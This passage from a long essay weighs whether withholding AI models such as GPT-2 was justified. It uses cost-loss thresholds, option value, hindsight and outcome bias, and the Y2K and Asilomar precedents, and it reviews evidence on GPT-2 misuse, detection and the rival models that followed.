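Subtracting p(1 − r)L from both sides leaves C < prL, and dividing by rL gives the cost-loss threshold:

p > C / (rL)

Suppose delay costs $50 million, the harm would cost $2 billion, and delay would prevent half of it. Withholding the model is then worthwhile if the probability of harm is above 50 / (0.5 × 2,000), or 5%. A developer who honestly estimates that probability at 8% should withhold the model, because immediate release has an expected cost of $160 million, while delay has an expected cost of $130 million ($50 million for the delay itself plus $80 million in remaining expected harm).

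If 100 developers in exactly this position all withheld, they would spend $5 billion on delay. In eight cases the danger would be real and each delay would save $1 billion, so the policy would save $8 billion, a net gain of $3 billion. In the other 92 cases, immediate release would have been uneventful, and each developer would have spent $50 million for nothing. Anyone who examined one of those 92 cases afterwards could show that the precaution had been unnecessary. But the developers could not have known beforehand which eight cases were dangerous, and never withholding would have cost more.

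The result depends heavily on r. If delay would prevent only a tenth of the loss, the threshold rises to 25% and withholding at 8% becomes a mistake. For withholding at 8% to be justified, delay has to prevent at least 31% of the loss. The complaint that students could easily replicate GPT-2 amounts to a claim that r was low. If r was low enough, withholding was a mistake even if OpenAI was right about how dangerous such models were. For Mythos Preview, r depends largely on how many of the flaws it had found defenders could fix before attackers got a similar model.

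The formula can test whether withholding was good for society only if C and L include everyone's costs and losses. A company loses revenue when it delays a product, but the public suffers most of the damage from a cyberattack, so a company that counts only its own losses will release too early. If delay costs the company very little, perhaps because it lacks the computers to serve many customers or gains publicity from the announcement, it may withhold a model over a risk that the public would accept after considering how the delay affects everyone who has to wait.

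### What a developer gains by waiting

The threshold treats delay as a fixed loss accepted to reduce the damage. But an AI developer can also learn something during the delay, which is a further reason to wait before taking a step it cannot undo. Economists call this benefit option value. Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher showed in 1974 how it applies to projects that would permanently destroy a natural area, and Claude Henry independently reached a similar result that year. Their point holds even for people who are not averse to risk. A land developer who waits can still build later and keeps the chance to use new knowledge, which building now would give up.

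Suppose releasing a model immediately would bring benefits worth 100, with a 10% chance of causing a loss of 600. The expected value is 100 − 0.1 × 600, or 40. This is positive, so the release would pass an ordinary cost-benefit test. But suppose the developer could spend a few months finding out for certain whether the model is safe. The delay would reduce the benefits of release to 80, and the developer would release the model only if it proved safe. There is a 90% chance of that, so waiting has an expected value of 0.9 × 80, or 72.

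In nine cases out of ten the model is safe and waiting gives up 20, an average loss of 18 across all ten. In the tenth case waiting avoids a net loss of 500, an average gain of 50. Waiting is therefore better than immediate release by 32 on average.

A developer who follows this policy should expect its releases to be uneventful. Nine times in ten it will announce a possible danger, test the model, release it and see nothing go wrong. In the tenth case it will find the danger and never release the model. With perfect testing, every model it releases will be harmless, so every release will be uneventful. Critics who cite an uneventful release as proof that the developer should not have waited are using information that it waited to get.

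No test is perfect. Suppose the tests clear every safe model but catch only half of the dangerous ones. The developer will then release a dangerous model 5% of the time, with a net loss of 520 each time, and the value of waiting falls from 72 to 46, which is still slightly better than immediate release. If the tests catch only 30% of dangerous models, waiting is worth about 36, and the developer should release at once. Waiting and immediate release are equally good when the tests catch about 38% of dangerous models. Tests that wrongly flag safe models as dangerous reduce the value of waiting further.

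The ability to recall a model also weakens the argument. If the developer could switch the model off at the first sign of trouble, limiting the loss to 100, immediate release would be worth 90, compared with 72 for waiting. Immediate release is the better choice whenever recall keeps the loss below 280. The argument therefore supports OpenAI's 2019 decision more than Anthropic's, because OpenAI could not recall published weights, whereas Anthropic could shut off its servers. But shutting off a hosted model does not undo damage already done with it, such as an attack on a power station.

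Waiting also has no option value if the developer learns nothing in the meantime. OpenAI's case for iterative deployment is strongest on this point, because developers discover some kinds of misuse only when people use a system. Releasing a model in steps is a compromise, with small early releases serving as experiments that inform the later ones. Robert Trager, an AI governance researcher at Oxford, told Nolan that iterative deployment works best when developers release models often and change them only slightly each time. A large jump in ability makes experience with the previous model less useful, which strengthens the case for a separate period of testing.

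Expecting to learn more later does not always justify more caution now. In a 2000 paper, Christian Gollier, Bruno Jullien and Nicolas Treich examined a risk that builds up gradually, such as pollution. A society that expects better information can also expect to adjust better later, which is a reason to accept more risk today. Economists use "prudence" to mean the tendency to save more when the future becomes more uncertain. For a common family of utility functions, the paper found that the prospect of better information justifies more caution now only if prudence is more than twice as strong as risk aversion. It is far from obvious whether people meet that condition.

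Publishing weights is close to the all-or-nothing choice that Arrow and Fisher studied. Hosted access, which a company can widen or narrow week by week, is more like the gradual risk in the later paper. Option value is therefore a good argument for delaying the publication of weights, but a weaker and more conditional one for delaying hosted access.

### How knowing the outcome changes people's judgement

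Critics of GPT-2's staged release know that nothing terrible followed, and psychologists have good reason to distrust judgements made with that knowledge. Hindsight bias is the tendency of people who know an outcome to overestimate how predictable it was. The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff demonstrated it in a 1975 paper, reprinted in a medical journal as Fischhoff (2003), *Hindsight ≠ foresight*.

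He gave students a description of an unfamiliar conflict, such as the war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal that began in 1814. The essay *Hindsight bias* describes five groups of students and four possible outcomes: a British victory, a Gurkha victory, and a stalemate with or without a peace settlement. He told four of the groups that the war had ended in a different one of these ways, and told the fifth group nothing about the result.

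Students in the fifth group gave a British victory an average probability of about 34%, compared with 57% among those who believed that the British had won. For a Gurkha victory, the average was 21% in the fifth group and 38% among students who believed that the Gurkhas had won. Fischhoff found that hearing of an outcome made it seem more likely, whether or not the report was true. He called this effect "creeping determinism", which AHRQ PSNet's *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (2005) describes as a tendency to see reported outcomes as relatively inevitable. In further experiments, he asked students to answer as if they did not know the outcome, or to predict the answers of people who did not. They still gave the reported outcome a higher probability than uninformed students did.

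FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight* lists three attempts to replicate the study, of which one succeeded and two failed. Chen and colleagues (2021) reproduced the effect from Fischhoff's second experiment with 890 participants, but Seda and colleagues (2025) concluded that the original experiment had low replicability. It would therefore be rash to assume that hindsight has greatly distorted opinions about GPT-2. But the case for judging decisions by the information available at the time does not depend on the size of this bias, because Jill was right to prescribe drug A even if every observer remembers the original odds perfectly.

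A second error, outcome bias, can occur even when people know the original odds. It is the tendency to rate a decision by its result when the decider had the same information either way. Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, tested for it by giving 20 students at the University of Pennsylvania descriptions of 15 medical decisions. In one, a 55-year-old man with chest pain could have a bypass operation that would relieve the pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70. The operation killed 8% of patients. His doctor decided to go ahead, and the man lived in one version and died in another.

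The students rated each decision from −3, for incorrect and inexcusable, to 3, for clearly correct. The doctor's decision to operate scored 0.85 on average when the man lived and −0.05 when he died. Across all the matched pairs of cases, success added 0.70 to the rating. The students rated the successful version higher in 44% of pairs, the failed version higher in 9%, and the two equally in the rest. These figures probably understate the bias, because each student saw both versions and many remembered their earlier answer. The effect was absent from one pair, about a doctor who ordered a worthless test.

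A much larger replication avoided the memory problem by showing each person only one version. In *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023) analysed answers from 692 people recruited online, using only the bypass case. On the same scale, people rated the decision 1.78 on average after a success and 0.68 after a death. The gap was larger when a doctor had made the decision (1.36 points) than when the patient had (0.86). Some participants may have suspected that the doctor knew something the description left out, in which case part of the gap is a reasonable inference and not a bias. Every participant was also told the outcome, so the study cannot separate credit for success from blame for failure.

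Only 44 of the 705 participants who completed the survey thought they should ignore the outcome, and even they rated the decision 0.75 points higher after a success. Most people seem willing to defend judging by results as a principle. That is sensible when the result reveals something about the decision, but it makes little sense in the bypass case, where participants already knew the chance of death and one patient's death did not change it.

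These experiments do not directly predict how people will judge a company that withholds a model and then sees a quiet release. But Baron and Hershey also studied monetary gambles, and found that people thought less of a decision when the rejected option turned out well. After a quiet release, immediate release looks like a rejected option that would have turned out well. If the finding carries over, people will tend to underrate the decision to wait, even though the absence of a disaster might otherwise count in its favour.

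The third group of experiments, published by Robin Dillon and Catherine Tinsley in 2008, concerns near misses, where luck prevents a disaster. Participants, some of whom worked for NASA, judged a fictional manager who had skipped checks before launching an unmanned spacecraft. In one version, the mission went smoothly. In another, a design flaw caused trouble, but the chance position of the sun saved the mission. In a third, the spacecraft was lost. People rated the manager about as highly after the near miss as after the smooth mission, although the near miss had exposed the flaw.

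Dillon and Tinsley also asked people whether to drive a Mars rover through a storm that had a 40% chance of wrecking its wheels. About three quarters of those who heard that the rover had survived earlier storms chose to drive on, compared with 13% of those who hadn't. Both groups accepted the 40% figure, so hearing about the earlier storms had made people more comfortable with the danger without lowering their estimate of it.

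A developer whose risky release goes well could make the same mistake with its next model. But the experimenters had decided in advance that the spacecraft had a flaw and that the storm was dangerous. Nobody can assume that GPT-2 was dangerous, because that is the question in dispute. It would be equally unjustified to assume that every quiet release was a near miss or that every one was a false alarm.

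The same biases would have helped the cautious side if someone had used GPT-2 to cause a scandal in 2020. Many people would then have decided that the danger had been obvious and that OpenAI's critics were fools. The experiments are a reason to distrust verdicts based on outcomes, whichever side those verdicts favor. They cannot show that OpenAI's estimate of the danger was reasonable, and some researchers already thought in February 2019 that the evidence for it was thin.

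### When the same standard condemns withholding

The ex ante defence works only if the developer made an honest estimate of p, C, L and r before it knew the outcome. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic published one. If a company says after a quiet release that it had always considered harm unlikely but possible, outsiders cannot check whether this is true. Once they know the outcome, the company's own staff may also misremember how worried they were. A dated written estimate would guard against this error and against the suspicion that the company invented the numbers later.

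Baron and Hershey accept that people may reasonably use outcomes to judge decisions when they do not know what the decider knew. If several space missions crash, outsiders can fairly suspect bad decisions even before they see the engineers' memos. Baron and Hershey think this inference is most useful when deciders have a motive to mislead people about their information. AI companies often have such a motive, and a company that discloses less has less reason to object when people judge it by results. An uneventful release is therefore some evidence that a developer with no published estimate had weaker grounds for its warning than it implied, though the evidence is slight if a well-founded warning would usually have been followed by an uneventful release too.

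Outcomes can also be a good reason to change later decisions. Baron and Hershey compare this to drawing cards from a deck with an unknown proportion of red cards, where each card drawn is evidence about the next. After watching people use GPT-2, OpenAI could reasonably have become less worried about similar models and released the next one sooner. The same evidence would be no reason to think that it should have released GPT-2 sooner.

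Timing is a harder problem for the defence. In the formula, p is the probability that releasing this model now would cause harm, and r is the share of that harm that this delay would prevent. Believing that language models will eventually be dangerous is not enough to estimate either number. Jack Clark acknowledged the difficulty five years after the GPT-2 announcement, in a passage quoted in Willison's *GPT-2 five years later* (2024). He compared AI forecasts to financial trading, where someone can be right about what will happen and still have little chance of getting the timing right. A nine-month delay does little good if the danger is five years away, unless people learn something during those months that helps them later.

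In *gpt2 five years on*, Clark also warned that people who demand strong action against AI risk can fail to see the opposition they create. If withholding one model makes the public or politicians hostile to later precautions, that damage should be counted in C. Counting it would raise the threshold, perhaps by a lot, though nobody has a good way to measure the damage.

The calculation can also favor release, unlike versions of the precautionary principle under which the mere possibility of grave harm is enough to justify caution. With the costs used earlier, a developer should withhold when the probability of harm is above 5%. Suppose another developer has good evidence that the probability is only 1% but withholds its model anyway, spending $50 million to save an expected $10 million. If a rival then releases a similar model and criminals use it to cause $2 billion of damage, newspapers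 will probably praise the cautious developer for its foresight. Its decision was still wrong, because it had no more reason to expect the attack than the rival did.

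## The case that caution itself kept the release quiet

A developer can defend a delay based on what it knew at the time and still admit that the model later proved harmless. Some defenders of caution go further and say that the danger was real, and that nothing happened because people took precautions against it.

If caution kept the release quiet, critics who cite the quiet as evidence against the warning are making a mistake known as the preparedness paradox. When a society prepares well for a disaster and so suffers little damage, people conclude that the disaster was never much of a threat. For example, governments cut much of the pollution that caused acid rain and the hole in the ozone layer. In 2022 the American commentator Matt Walsh observed that nobody talks about either problem any more, and suggested that they had never been worth worrying about.

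A self-defeating prophecy is a prediction that leads people to prevent the event it predicts. In the Bible, Jonah announces that God will destroy Nineveh, its people mend their ways, and God spares the city. The preparedness paradox, by contrast, is a mistake that people make afterwards, and they can make it even if nobody issued a public warning, for instance when a company quietly adds filters to a model.

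Precautions could have kept a release quiet, but the quiet is hardly any evidence that they did. Suppose developers withhold 1,000 models and later release them. 700 were harmless all along, 150 were dangerous until precautions made them safe, and 150 are still dangerous because the precautions failed. At the rates used earlier, investigators wrongly blame 2% of the safe models for an incident within a year, and 40% of the dangerous ones cause one. That leaves 923 quiet models, of which 686 were always harmless, 147 became safe through precautions, and 90 are still dangerous. Precautions made 16% of the quiet models safe, compared with 15% of all the models released, while the share that were always harmless rises from 70% to 74%.

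Among the quiet models, those that were always harmless outnumber those that caution made safe by 14 to 3, the same ratio as before. A quiet year therefore cannot settle whether the precautions worked or were unnecessary, and people on either side need other evidence.

### How withholding could prevent harm

Waiting prevents harm only if something changes before the release. Defenders could use the time to prepare, the developer could add safeguards, or other developments could mean that the model adds little to what people can already do. Each of these changes would leave different evidence.

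If defenders used the time, there should be dated records of specific weaknesses they fixed between the announcement and the release, such as the flaws that organisations fixed through Project Glasswing. The evidence would be stronger if attackers later tried those weaknesses and succeeded only against organisations that had not installed the fixes. For GPT-2, the equivalent would be evidence that a website installed a tool for detecting machine-written text during the nine months and then used it to catch spammers. A research paper about detection would not be enough, because a detector does not hinder spammers until somebody uses it.

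Safeguards cannot explain why GPT-2's release was quiet, because OpenAI eventually published the same model it had withheld. They might explain a quiet period after the release of Fable 5. If so, Anthropic should have logs of people who asked for help with an attack and didn't get it, and some of those people should turn up using other models. Attackers who got around the filters should also have done more damage than those who didn't. A high count of blocked requests would be weaker evidence, because students and security professionals also ask about hacking, and many would-be attackers could not have carried out an attack anyway.

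The world can also change in ways that have little to do with the developer. Email providers might improve their spam filters for their own reasons, or rival companies might release equally capable models. If the filters improved, waiting would prevent harm even though the developer had done nothing else. If criminals were already using rival models to do the damage the developer feared, the warning was right but withholding achieved little. If the rival models were freely available and nobody did serious harm with them, the danger was probably smaller than the developer thought.

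### The release that nobody observed

To show that waiting prevented harm, its defenders have to compare what happened with what would have happened without the delay or the safeguards. In February 2019, OpenAI was deciding whether to release the full GPT-2 to a public that had barely heard of such programs. The release that people now call uneventful came in November, after nine months of publicity. The difference is greater for Mythos Preview, because the public got Fable 5, with its safeguards, instead. Nobody can observe what releasing Mythos Preview in April would have done, so any comparison needs a stand-in for that release.

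One possible comparison is a similar model that somebody else released without delay, such as an outsider's copy of GPT-2. The comparison is fair only if that model was about as capable and as easy to obtain. Developers may skip the delay because their models are weaker, in which case a lack of harm is little evidence about the stronger model.

Leaks avoid this problem, since the developer does not choose when they happen. Irene Solaiman (2023), in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, describes one from 2022. Stability AI offered its image generator, Stable Diffusion, as a hosted service before publishing the weights, and somebody leaked the weights after 12 days. Any extra harm in the period that followed would roughly measure the value of the rest of the delay. That harm would be difficult to measure because, as Solaiman points out, people may struggle to trace an AI system's effects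 back to that system. If a company already plans to publish the weights, a leak tests only the value of the remaining delay.

A better comparison would be a place where people faced the same danger and did little about it. The year-2000 computer bug offers such a comparison, but AI models seldom do, because a model on the internet reaches most countries at once.

### The year-2000 bug

In the 1960s and 1970s, computer storage was so expensive that programmers wrote years with two digits. Their programs might treat the year 2000 as 1900. By the late 1990s, many people expected widespread failures on 1 January 2000 in payrolls, accounts and perhaps the microchips that controlled lifts and air navigation.

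Governments and companies, mostly in English-speaking countries, spent heavily on replacing faulty code and equipment. The Conversation's *If you think the millennium bug was a hoax* puts the worldwide cost at around US$300 billion, while *The Y2K scare*, by the Australian economist John Quiggin (2005), puts it at up to US$500 billion. The official estimate for Australia was A$12 billion, which Quiggin suspects is too high.

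When the year 2000 began in New Zealand and Australia, the worst problem reported in either country was a bus ticket machine that stamped the wrong date. The results from those two countries alone could have left one side crediting the repairs and the other calling them a waste.

But other countries had done much less. Italy's official body on the problem first met in February 1999, and its head estimated that only 15% of Italians knew what the bug was. A British group, Taskforce 2000, advised travellers to avoid Italy, Germany and several other countries for five weeks around New Year. Eastern Europe had almost entirely ignored the problem. As midnight approached New York, computers in all these places were clearly still working. Small businesses and schools that had not prepared reopened in January with few or no problems. Donella Meadows (2000), an environmental scientist who had spent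 much of her career issuing warnings, wrote that month that the self-congratulatory explanation had "lost all credibility" as midnight passed through Asia and Russia.

Defenders of the spending replied that the unprepared countries were less technically advanced and so had less to lose. Quiggin accepts this for very poor countries but finds it absurd for Italy, where computers were everywhere. He adds that countries that relied on old mainframes should have suffered most if the official account of the bug was correct.

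Defenders also argued that those who had not prepared benefited from American work, in a sort of herd immunity. This is more plausible than Quiggin allows, because an Italian company that ran American software could install the American repair, perhaps in a routine update and without thinking about the bug. Quiggin objects that the official account required people to check vast numbers of individual devices, which no foreign programmer could have done for them. He also asks why Australia could not have copied Italy and saved its money.

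The comparison is therefore strong evidence that most organisations did not need to check all their devices, but much weaker evidence about what would have happened if nobody anywhere had repaired the common software. It also doesn't show whether critical systems would have worked without repairs, because Italy did work on those.

Quiggin thinks officials could have known most of this before the deadline. Many organisations began their 2000 financial year during 1999, so their programs were already handling the new dates. The consultancy Gartner had estimated that 35% of failures would occur in 1999. Nobody reported the failure of a critical system that year, so Quiggin's best estimate of such failures in 2000 was zero.

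The rule of three makes this slightly less conclusive. If 35% of the failures should already have occurred and none had, the evidence was still compatible with an average of five or six still to come (3 × 65/35). Repairs may also explain part of the calm in 1999, although Quiggin notes that some of the organisations were poorly prepared. Even so, five or six critical failures would have been far less serious than the collapse some people were stockpiling food for.

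After New Year, some defenders of the programme predicted that most of the trouble was still to come. *The Y2K scare* (Quiggin, 2004), an earlier version of the same paper, mentions one who listed sixteen critical dates during 2000. The rest of the year was quiet too, and within months governments closed programmes they had planned to run for years.

People who did the repairs have a different view. In the comments on *Y2K*, Quiggin's return to the subject 25 years later, a software engineer who had worked on medical laboratory systems recalled finding faults that would have affected companies such as one that ran pathology tests for millions of patients in Queensland. Samples perish and some tests are urgent, so even a short failure would have left a backlog that staff had to clear quickly. Another commenter suspected that Australia's welfare system would have failed to pay large numbers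 of people, perhaps for hours or days, but admitted they had found no real faults themselves.

These are unverified recollections, but the engineer was specific about the system, the fault and the patients who would have suffered. Quiggin replied that such accounts confirmed his view. He had always accepted that organisations should repair critical systems in advance, and he recommended "fix on failure", or waiting until something breaks before mending it, for the rest. He had sat on the board of a government body that had no date-critical systems but received advice to check its microwave ovens.

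Engineers could also see what would have happened without a repair, at least for one machine at a time, by setting a test system's clock forward to 2000 and running the unrepaired program. Meadows describes crews testing power plants and navigation systems by running their clocks forward. A programmer who watched a payroll program crash in such a test had good evidence that the repair prevented a crash in January 2000, though not that the crash would have mattered much.

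In *A precautionary tale*, Phillimore and Davison (2002) regarded the Y2K repair campaign as an unexpected case of the precautionary principle, because the corporations and governments that championed it routinely opposed precautions against global warming. They asked why people had acted so quickly on Y2K and so slowly on environmental dangers, and what environmental policy could learn from the difference.

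Quiggin thinks officials overprepared because they feared blame. An official who recommended fixing systems only after they failed would get little thanks for saving money and might face a lawsuit if something broke. Recommending that everything be checked was safe either way, because officials could credit the programme if nothing happened. This personal incentive makes their satisfaction afterwards poor evidence that the work was necessary. The Australian government's 17-page account of its programme did not attempt to compare costs with benefits.

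### The pause in recombinant DNA research

The year-2000 bug allows a comparison between countries. Recombinant DNA research allows one over time, because scientists began with strict precautions and later dropped most of them.

Recombinant DNA is DNA joined from different organisms. In the early 1970s Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, planned to put DNA from a monkey virus that can cause cancer into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Another biologist, Robert Pollack, worried that the bacteria might escape and infect people, and Berg gave up that part of the work. Then other researchers found a much easier way to join DNA, and Berg began getting calls from scientists who wanted to try alarming experiments they had not thought through.

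In July 1974 Berg and ten others published an open letter, *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, asking colleagues to defer the most worrying experiments until somebody had evaluated the hazards. James Watson, who had helped discover the structure of DNA, also signed it. Scientists everywhere observed the moratorium until February 1975, when more than 140 of them met at Asilomar in California and agreed to resume under safety rules that were stricter for experiments with a higher estimated risk. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funded much of the research in America, made similar rules a condition of its grants.

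The feared accidents did not happen. According to Distillations' *An Absolute Good?* (2025), Berg drafted a new letter in February 1978, which he never published, reporting that more than 250 studies had given no indication of harm. The evidence was still modest, since by the rule of three, 250 harmless studies are compatible with a rate of harm as high as 1.2% per study. The scientists had also been working under the new rules, so a defender of caution could have said that the rules had kept everyone safe.

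Later experience ruled out that explanation for most of the research. By January 1980 the NIH had moved nearly all experiments to its lowest level of restriction. In *The recombinant DNA controversy*, Berg and Singer (1995) reported that most were unregulated and that pupils did them in good high schools. In *Asilomar and recombinant DNA*, Berg (2004) counted hundreds of millions of experiments, with no documented hazard to public health. If strict rules had been holding back a serious danger, harm should have appeared as the rules were lifted. This reasoning doesn't cover the few experiments that scientists considered most dangerous, because those stayed under special controls.

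One of the original safeguards, crippled strains of *E. coli* bred to die outside the laboratory, was also weaker than scientists believed. *The Asilomar Conference* (Grace, 2015), a study of what the episode can teach people worried about AI, reports that the geneticist George Church and his colleagues later tested such strains and found that they could survive on nutrients from broken wild bacteria. This makes it a little less likely that containment explains the early absence of incidents, though nobody knows how many of the crippled bacteria escaped.

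The uneventful record also covers only accidents. The Asilomar organisers had left biological weapons off the agenda, and after the Soviet Union collapsed, evidence emerged that its weapons scientists had been using recombinant DNA.

Berg and Watson agreed that the feared accidents had not happened but drew opposite lessons. Berg accepted that the people who had seen no risk were right. A quarter-century after Asilomar, in a remark Grace quotes, he said that "we overestimated the risks", but that scientists had had no data and it was sensible to be prudent. He told Grace that members of his committee had thought the experiments probably carried little or no risk, but that none of them could say the risk was zero. If so, the quiet that followed was what they had expected. Berg also believed that the pause had won the public's trust and helped scientists avoid restrictive laws.

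Watson had turned against the moratorium before the Asilomar meeting, so his opposition did not come from hindsight. In 1977 he called the affair "hopelessly overblown" and compared it to the rush to build fallout shelters in the early 1960s. In a later essay, *All for the Good*, he concluded that scientists should never postpone clearly useful experiments "for fear of dangers that can't be quantified." He was thinking of the harm to cancer research. In an interview recorded in 2008 and 2009, *Dangers in the lab?*, he said ordinary recombinant work was delayed two years and work on cancer viruses four. The moratorium lasted only seven months, so most of that delay came from the rules and disputes that followed it.

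Watson's rule is too strong. A danger can be large even if nobody has measured it, and his rule would allow almost any useful experiment whose risks nobody had studied. But he is more specific about the drawbacks of caution than Berg is about its benefits, since he can say which experiments were delayed and for how long.

Berg's claim about restrictive laws has the same problem as a claim to have prevented accidents, because nobody knows what politicians would have done if the scientists had kept quiet. They might have done less, since news of Asilomar helped start a public row over the research. Cambridge, Massachusetts, suspended some of it for several months, and members of Congress introduced 16 bills to regulate it. In 1977 Berg called the experience "nightmarish and disastrous." David Baltimore, another signatory, said decades later that things would have been much worse if the scientists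 had not acted as they did.

Grace reached no firm conclusion about whether the scientists should have known better in 1975. She found no strong evidence that they had been close to disaster, and no strong argument for safety that they should have noticed at the time.

### When caution deserves the credit

Both histories suggest that caution deserves credit for a quiet outcome only if someone can identify a specific harm it prevented, or a comparable case without it that turned out worse.

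The laboratory engineer's Y2K repairs probably did prevent failures, because the faults were real and the date was certain to arrive. Checking microwave ovens made no difference, since people who didn't check theirs were no worse off. The moratorium on recombinant DNA research can't be credited with preventing dangerous new organisms. The Asilomar conference did teach newcomers to handle microbes more carefully, but that would have been useful even if recombinant DNA had carried no risk.

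A precaution can be reasonable even if it fails the test. Berg could defend the moratorium based on what scientists knew in 1974, as Brundage defends OpenAI's delay based on what the company knew in 2019. But the lack of accidents did not prove that the moratorium had worked.

Security flaws are harder to judge than the year-2000 bug, because a flaw does no damage until an attacker finds it and decides to use it, which may never happen. An engineer can prove that an attack works by running it against an unrepaired copy of a program, much as others ran clocks forward in 1999, but this does not show that anyone would have attacked before the owners repaired the flaw anyway. More convincing evidence would be a counterpart to Italy that fared badly: organisations that skipped the repairs and suffered attacks, while others running the same software made the repairs and escaped them.

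## GPT-2 after its full release, and the claim that the warning was early

OpenAI published the full GPT-2 on 5 November 2019 and reported the same day that it had seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far." The public had been able to download the second-largest version for eleven weeks, but could not download OpenAI's largest version until that day. The statement is therefore evidence about the smaller models, not about what followed the full release.

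### How OpenAI looked for misuse

Solaiman and colleagues grouped potential misusers of GPT-2 by skill. The least skilled were curious or ideologically motivated people with few resources. The middle group was programmers who could build a product, such as a spam generator. The most skilled were "advanced persistent threats", a security term for capable, well-funded groups, often backed by a state, with long-term aims.

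OpenAI monitored the first two groups by reading websites and anonymous forums where people had previously spread disinformation or organised hate campaigns. It treated discussion there as an early sign of what people might be building in private. It found some discussion of misusing GPT-2 and a few explicit plans, but no attacks and no clear cases of people sharing malicious code. The discussion had declined by the middle of May. The people involved seemed to know little about machine learning, so OpenAI attributed their interest to the press coverage. By November it had also seen people discuss using GPT-2 for spam and phishing, but had not seen anyone write the software to do it.

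This method catches amateurs who talk about their plans but misses a spammer who works alone and says nothing. OpenAI admitted that the most skilled groups were very hard to observe and that it could not devote significant resources to them. It knew that several governments had experimented with GPT-2 and other language models, but did not say what they had done. In February, Howard had thought the most likely abuser was a foreign power expanding an existing disinformation campaign, so OpenAI's monitoring was weakest against the threat that worried him most.

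OpenAI's experience with GPT-3 suggests how much misuse of GPT-2 it could have missed. From June 2020 it offered GPT-3 through hosted access, which let it see how customers used the model. *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022) reports that by March 2022 OpenAI had detected and stopped hundreds of actors who were trying to misuse GPT-3. GPT-3 was better than GPT-2 and easier to use, so it probably attracted more misuse, but some of the difference in detected misuse must come from OpenAI's ability to monitor how GPT-3 was used. One example was spam promoting dubious medical products. Someone advertising a fake remedy has no reason to announce it on a forum, and if they used GPT-2, OpenAI had no record to search.

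### How convincing the text was, and how easy to detect

OpenAI's partners studied what people could do with GPT-2, not what anyone did with it. Sarah Kreps and Miles McCain at Cornell University gave the model the opening of a real New York Times article and had it write the rest. They then picked the most readable results to show to members of the public. Readers found stories from the 355-million-parameter model credible about 66% of the time. They found stories from the two larger models credible around 75% of the time, about the same as real New York Times articles.

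Choosing the best samples by hand makes a model look better than it is, and a propagandist who wanted thousands of articles could not select them that way. Kreps and McCain therefore ran a second study that used a program to filter the samples. They asked readers how clear, accurate and believable each story was and combined the answers into a credibility score out of 10. The 355-million-parameter model scored 6.07, the 774-million-parameter model 6.72 and the full model 6.91. Many readers noticed mistakes but explained them away because the story sounded plausible.

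OpenAI said the small gain at the last step made it more inclined to publish the full model. That was reasonable, since the public already had a model nearly as convincing. But it also implies that withholding the largest version after August could not have prevented much deception.

To test whether extremists could adapt GPT-2, researchers at the Middlebury Institute trained copies of it on material such as the manifestos of white supremacist killers and translated speeches by the leader of Islamic State. They then had each copy continue the sentence "The greatest danger facing the world today is". The results mostly kept to the vocabulary and themes of the training texts. The output of one copy trained on white supremacist material attacked Christianity for several lines before returning to attacks on Islam, apparently because a manifesto had set out arguments against Christianity to refute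 them. The researchers thought the output was good enough for flooding comment threads, where a post only has to be roughly relevant. They did not report that any extremist group had tried this.

OpenAI also built a detector that recognised text from the full model with about 95% accuracy. Nobody could have used it to reliably count GPT-2's output across the web, because even a small error rate produces many false positives when most text is human. Suppose that GPT-2 wrote 100 of every 10,000 posts on a website, and that the detector is right 95% of the time about both kinds. It will flag 95 of the GPT-2 posts and 495 of the 9,900 human ones, so only about one flagged post in six will be GPT-2's. Accuracy also fell below 90% for passages shorter than about 70 words, which include many social media comments.

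A large campaign would have been easier to spot than scattered misuse. The Middlebury researchers tried a different detector, which missed most of the text from their extremist models but rarely flagged human writing. If such a detector flags even one or two per cent of a network's posts, investigators have good reason to suspect the whole network. Platforms also look for accounts that share an internet address or post at suspicious times, which works however well the posts are written. Solaiman and colleagues found this somewhat reassuring, because it meant that better machine writing alone would not enable major misuse. The apparent calm is therefore moderately good evidence that nobody used GPT-2 to flood a big platform, but poor evidence that nobody used it for fake reviews.

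### The copies that other people released

The best available comparison for OpenAI's cautious release is with researchers who built similar models and were less cautious with them. The fullest account is Shevlane's *The Artefacts of Intelligence*, an Oxford doctoral thesis based on 42 interviews. He estimates that without OpenAI's decision, a malicious person could have downloaded a model like the full GPT-2 about four to seven months earlier.

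| Date in 2019 | Model and makers | What the public could download |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | Grover, University of Washington and Allen Institute for AI | Smaller versions and the training code |
| June | Connor Leahy's copy of GPT-2 | Code only |
| August | Megatron, Nvidia | Code only |
| 20 August | GPT-2, 774 million parameters | The model |
| 22 August | OpenGPT-2, two Brown University students | A model of about the full GPT-2's size and quality |
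| September | CTRL, Salesforce | A model slightly larger than GPT-2 |
| September | Grover, largest version | The model |
| 5 November | GPT-2, 1.5 billion parameters | The model |

Grover's makers designed it to write fake news so that they could study how to detect it. People rated its propaganda as more trustworthy than propaganda written by humans. The team kept the largest version off the internet at first but gave it to researchers who asked by email. The lead author, Rowan Zellers, told Shevlane that he checked applicants by Googling their names.

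Leahy's copy of GPT-2 was much less of a threat than it first appeared. Leahy's *Addendum* (2019) reports the copy's perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts the next word, on LAMBADA, a test of long passages. GPT-2 scored 8.6 and the copy scored 109, worse than the previous record of 99 that OpenAI reported. Leahy had used at least as much hardware as OpenAI, so a published method and a powerful computer did not guarantee a working copy.

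Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, the Brown students, did succeed, with a model that fell between the two largest versions of GPT-2 on most tests. They used about $500,000 worth of free computing from Google, though Gokaslan told Shevlane that most of it was wasted and a patient person could have done the job for under $10,000. They published their model 75 days before the end of OpenAI's 264-day delay, and for those 75 days OpenAI was withholding a model that had a near-equivalent on the open internet.

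Salesforce's CTRL may have been more useful to a propagandist than GPT-2, because its users could specify the kind of text they wanted, such as posts in the style of a Reddit forum about conspiracy theories. Critics had argued that GPT-2 was too hard to steer to be much use to malicious people, an obstacle that CTRL largely removed.

OpenAI's November report covers the weeks after these releases and describes no significant move towards misusing language models. Jack Clark's later review of the episode also mentions OpenGPT-2, Grover and CTRL, but describes no serious harm from any of them. This limited evidence favours the view that models of this strength were not very dangerous over the view that OpenAI's caution kept people safe.

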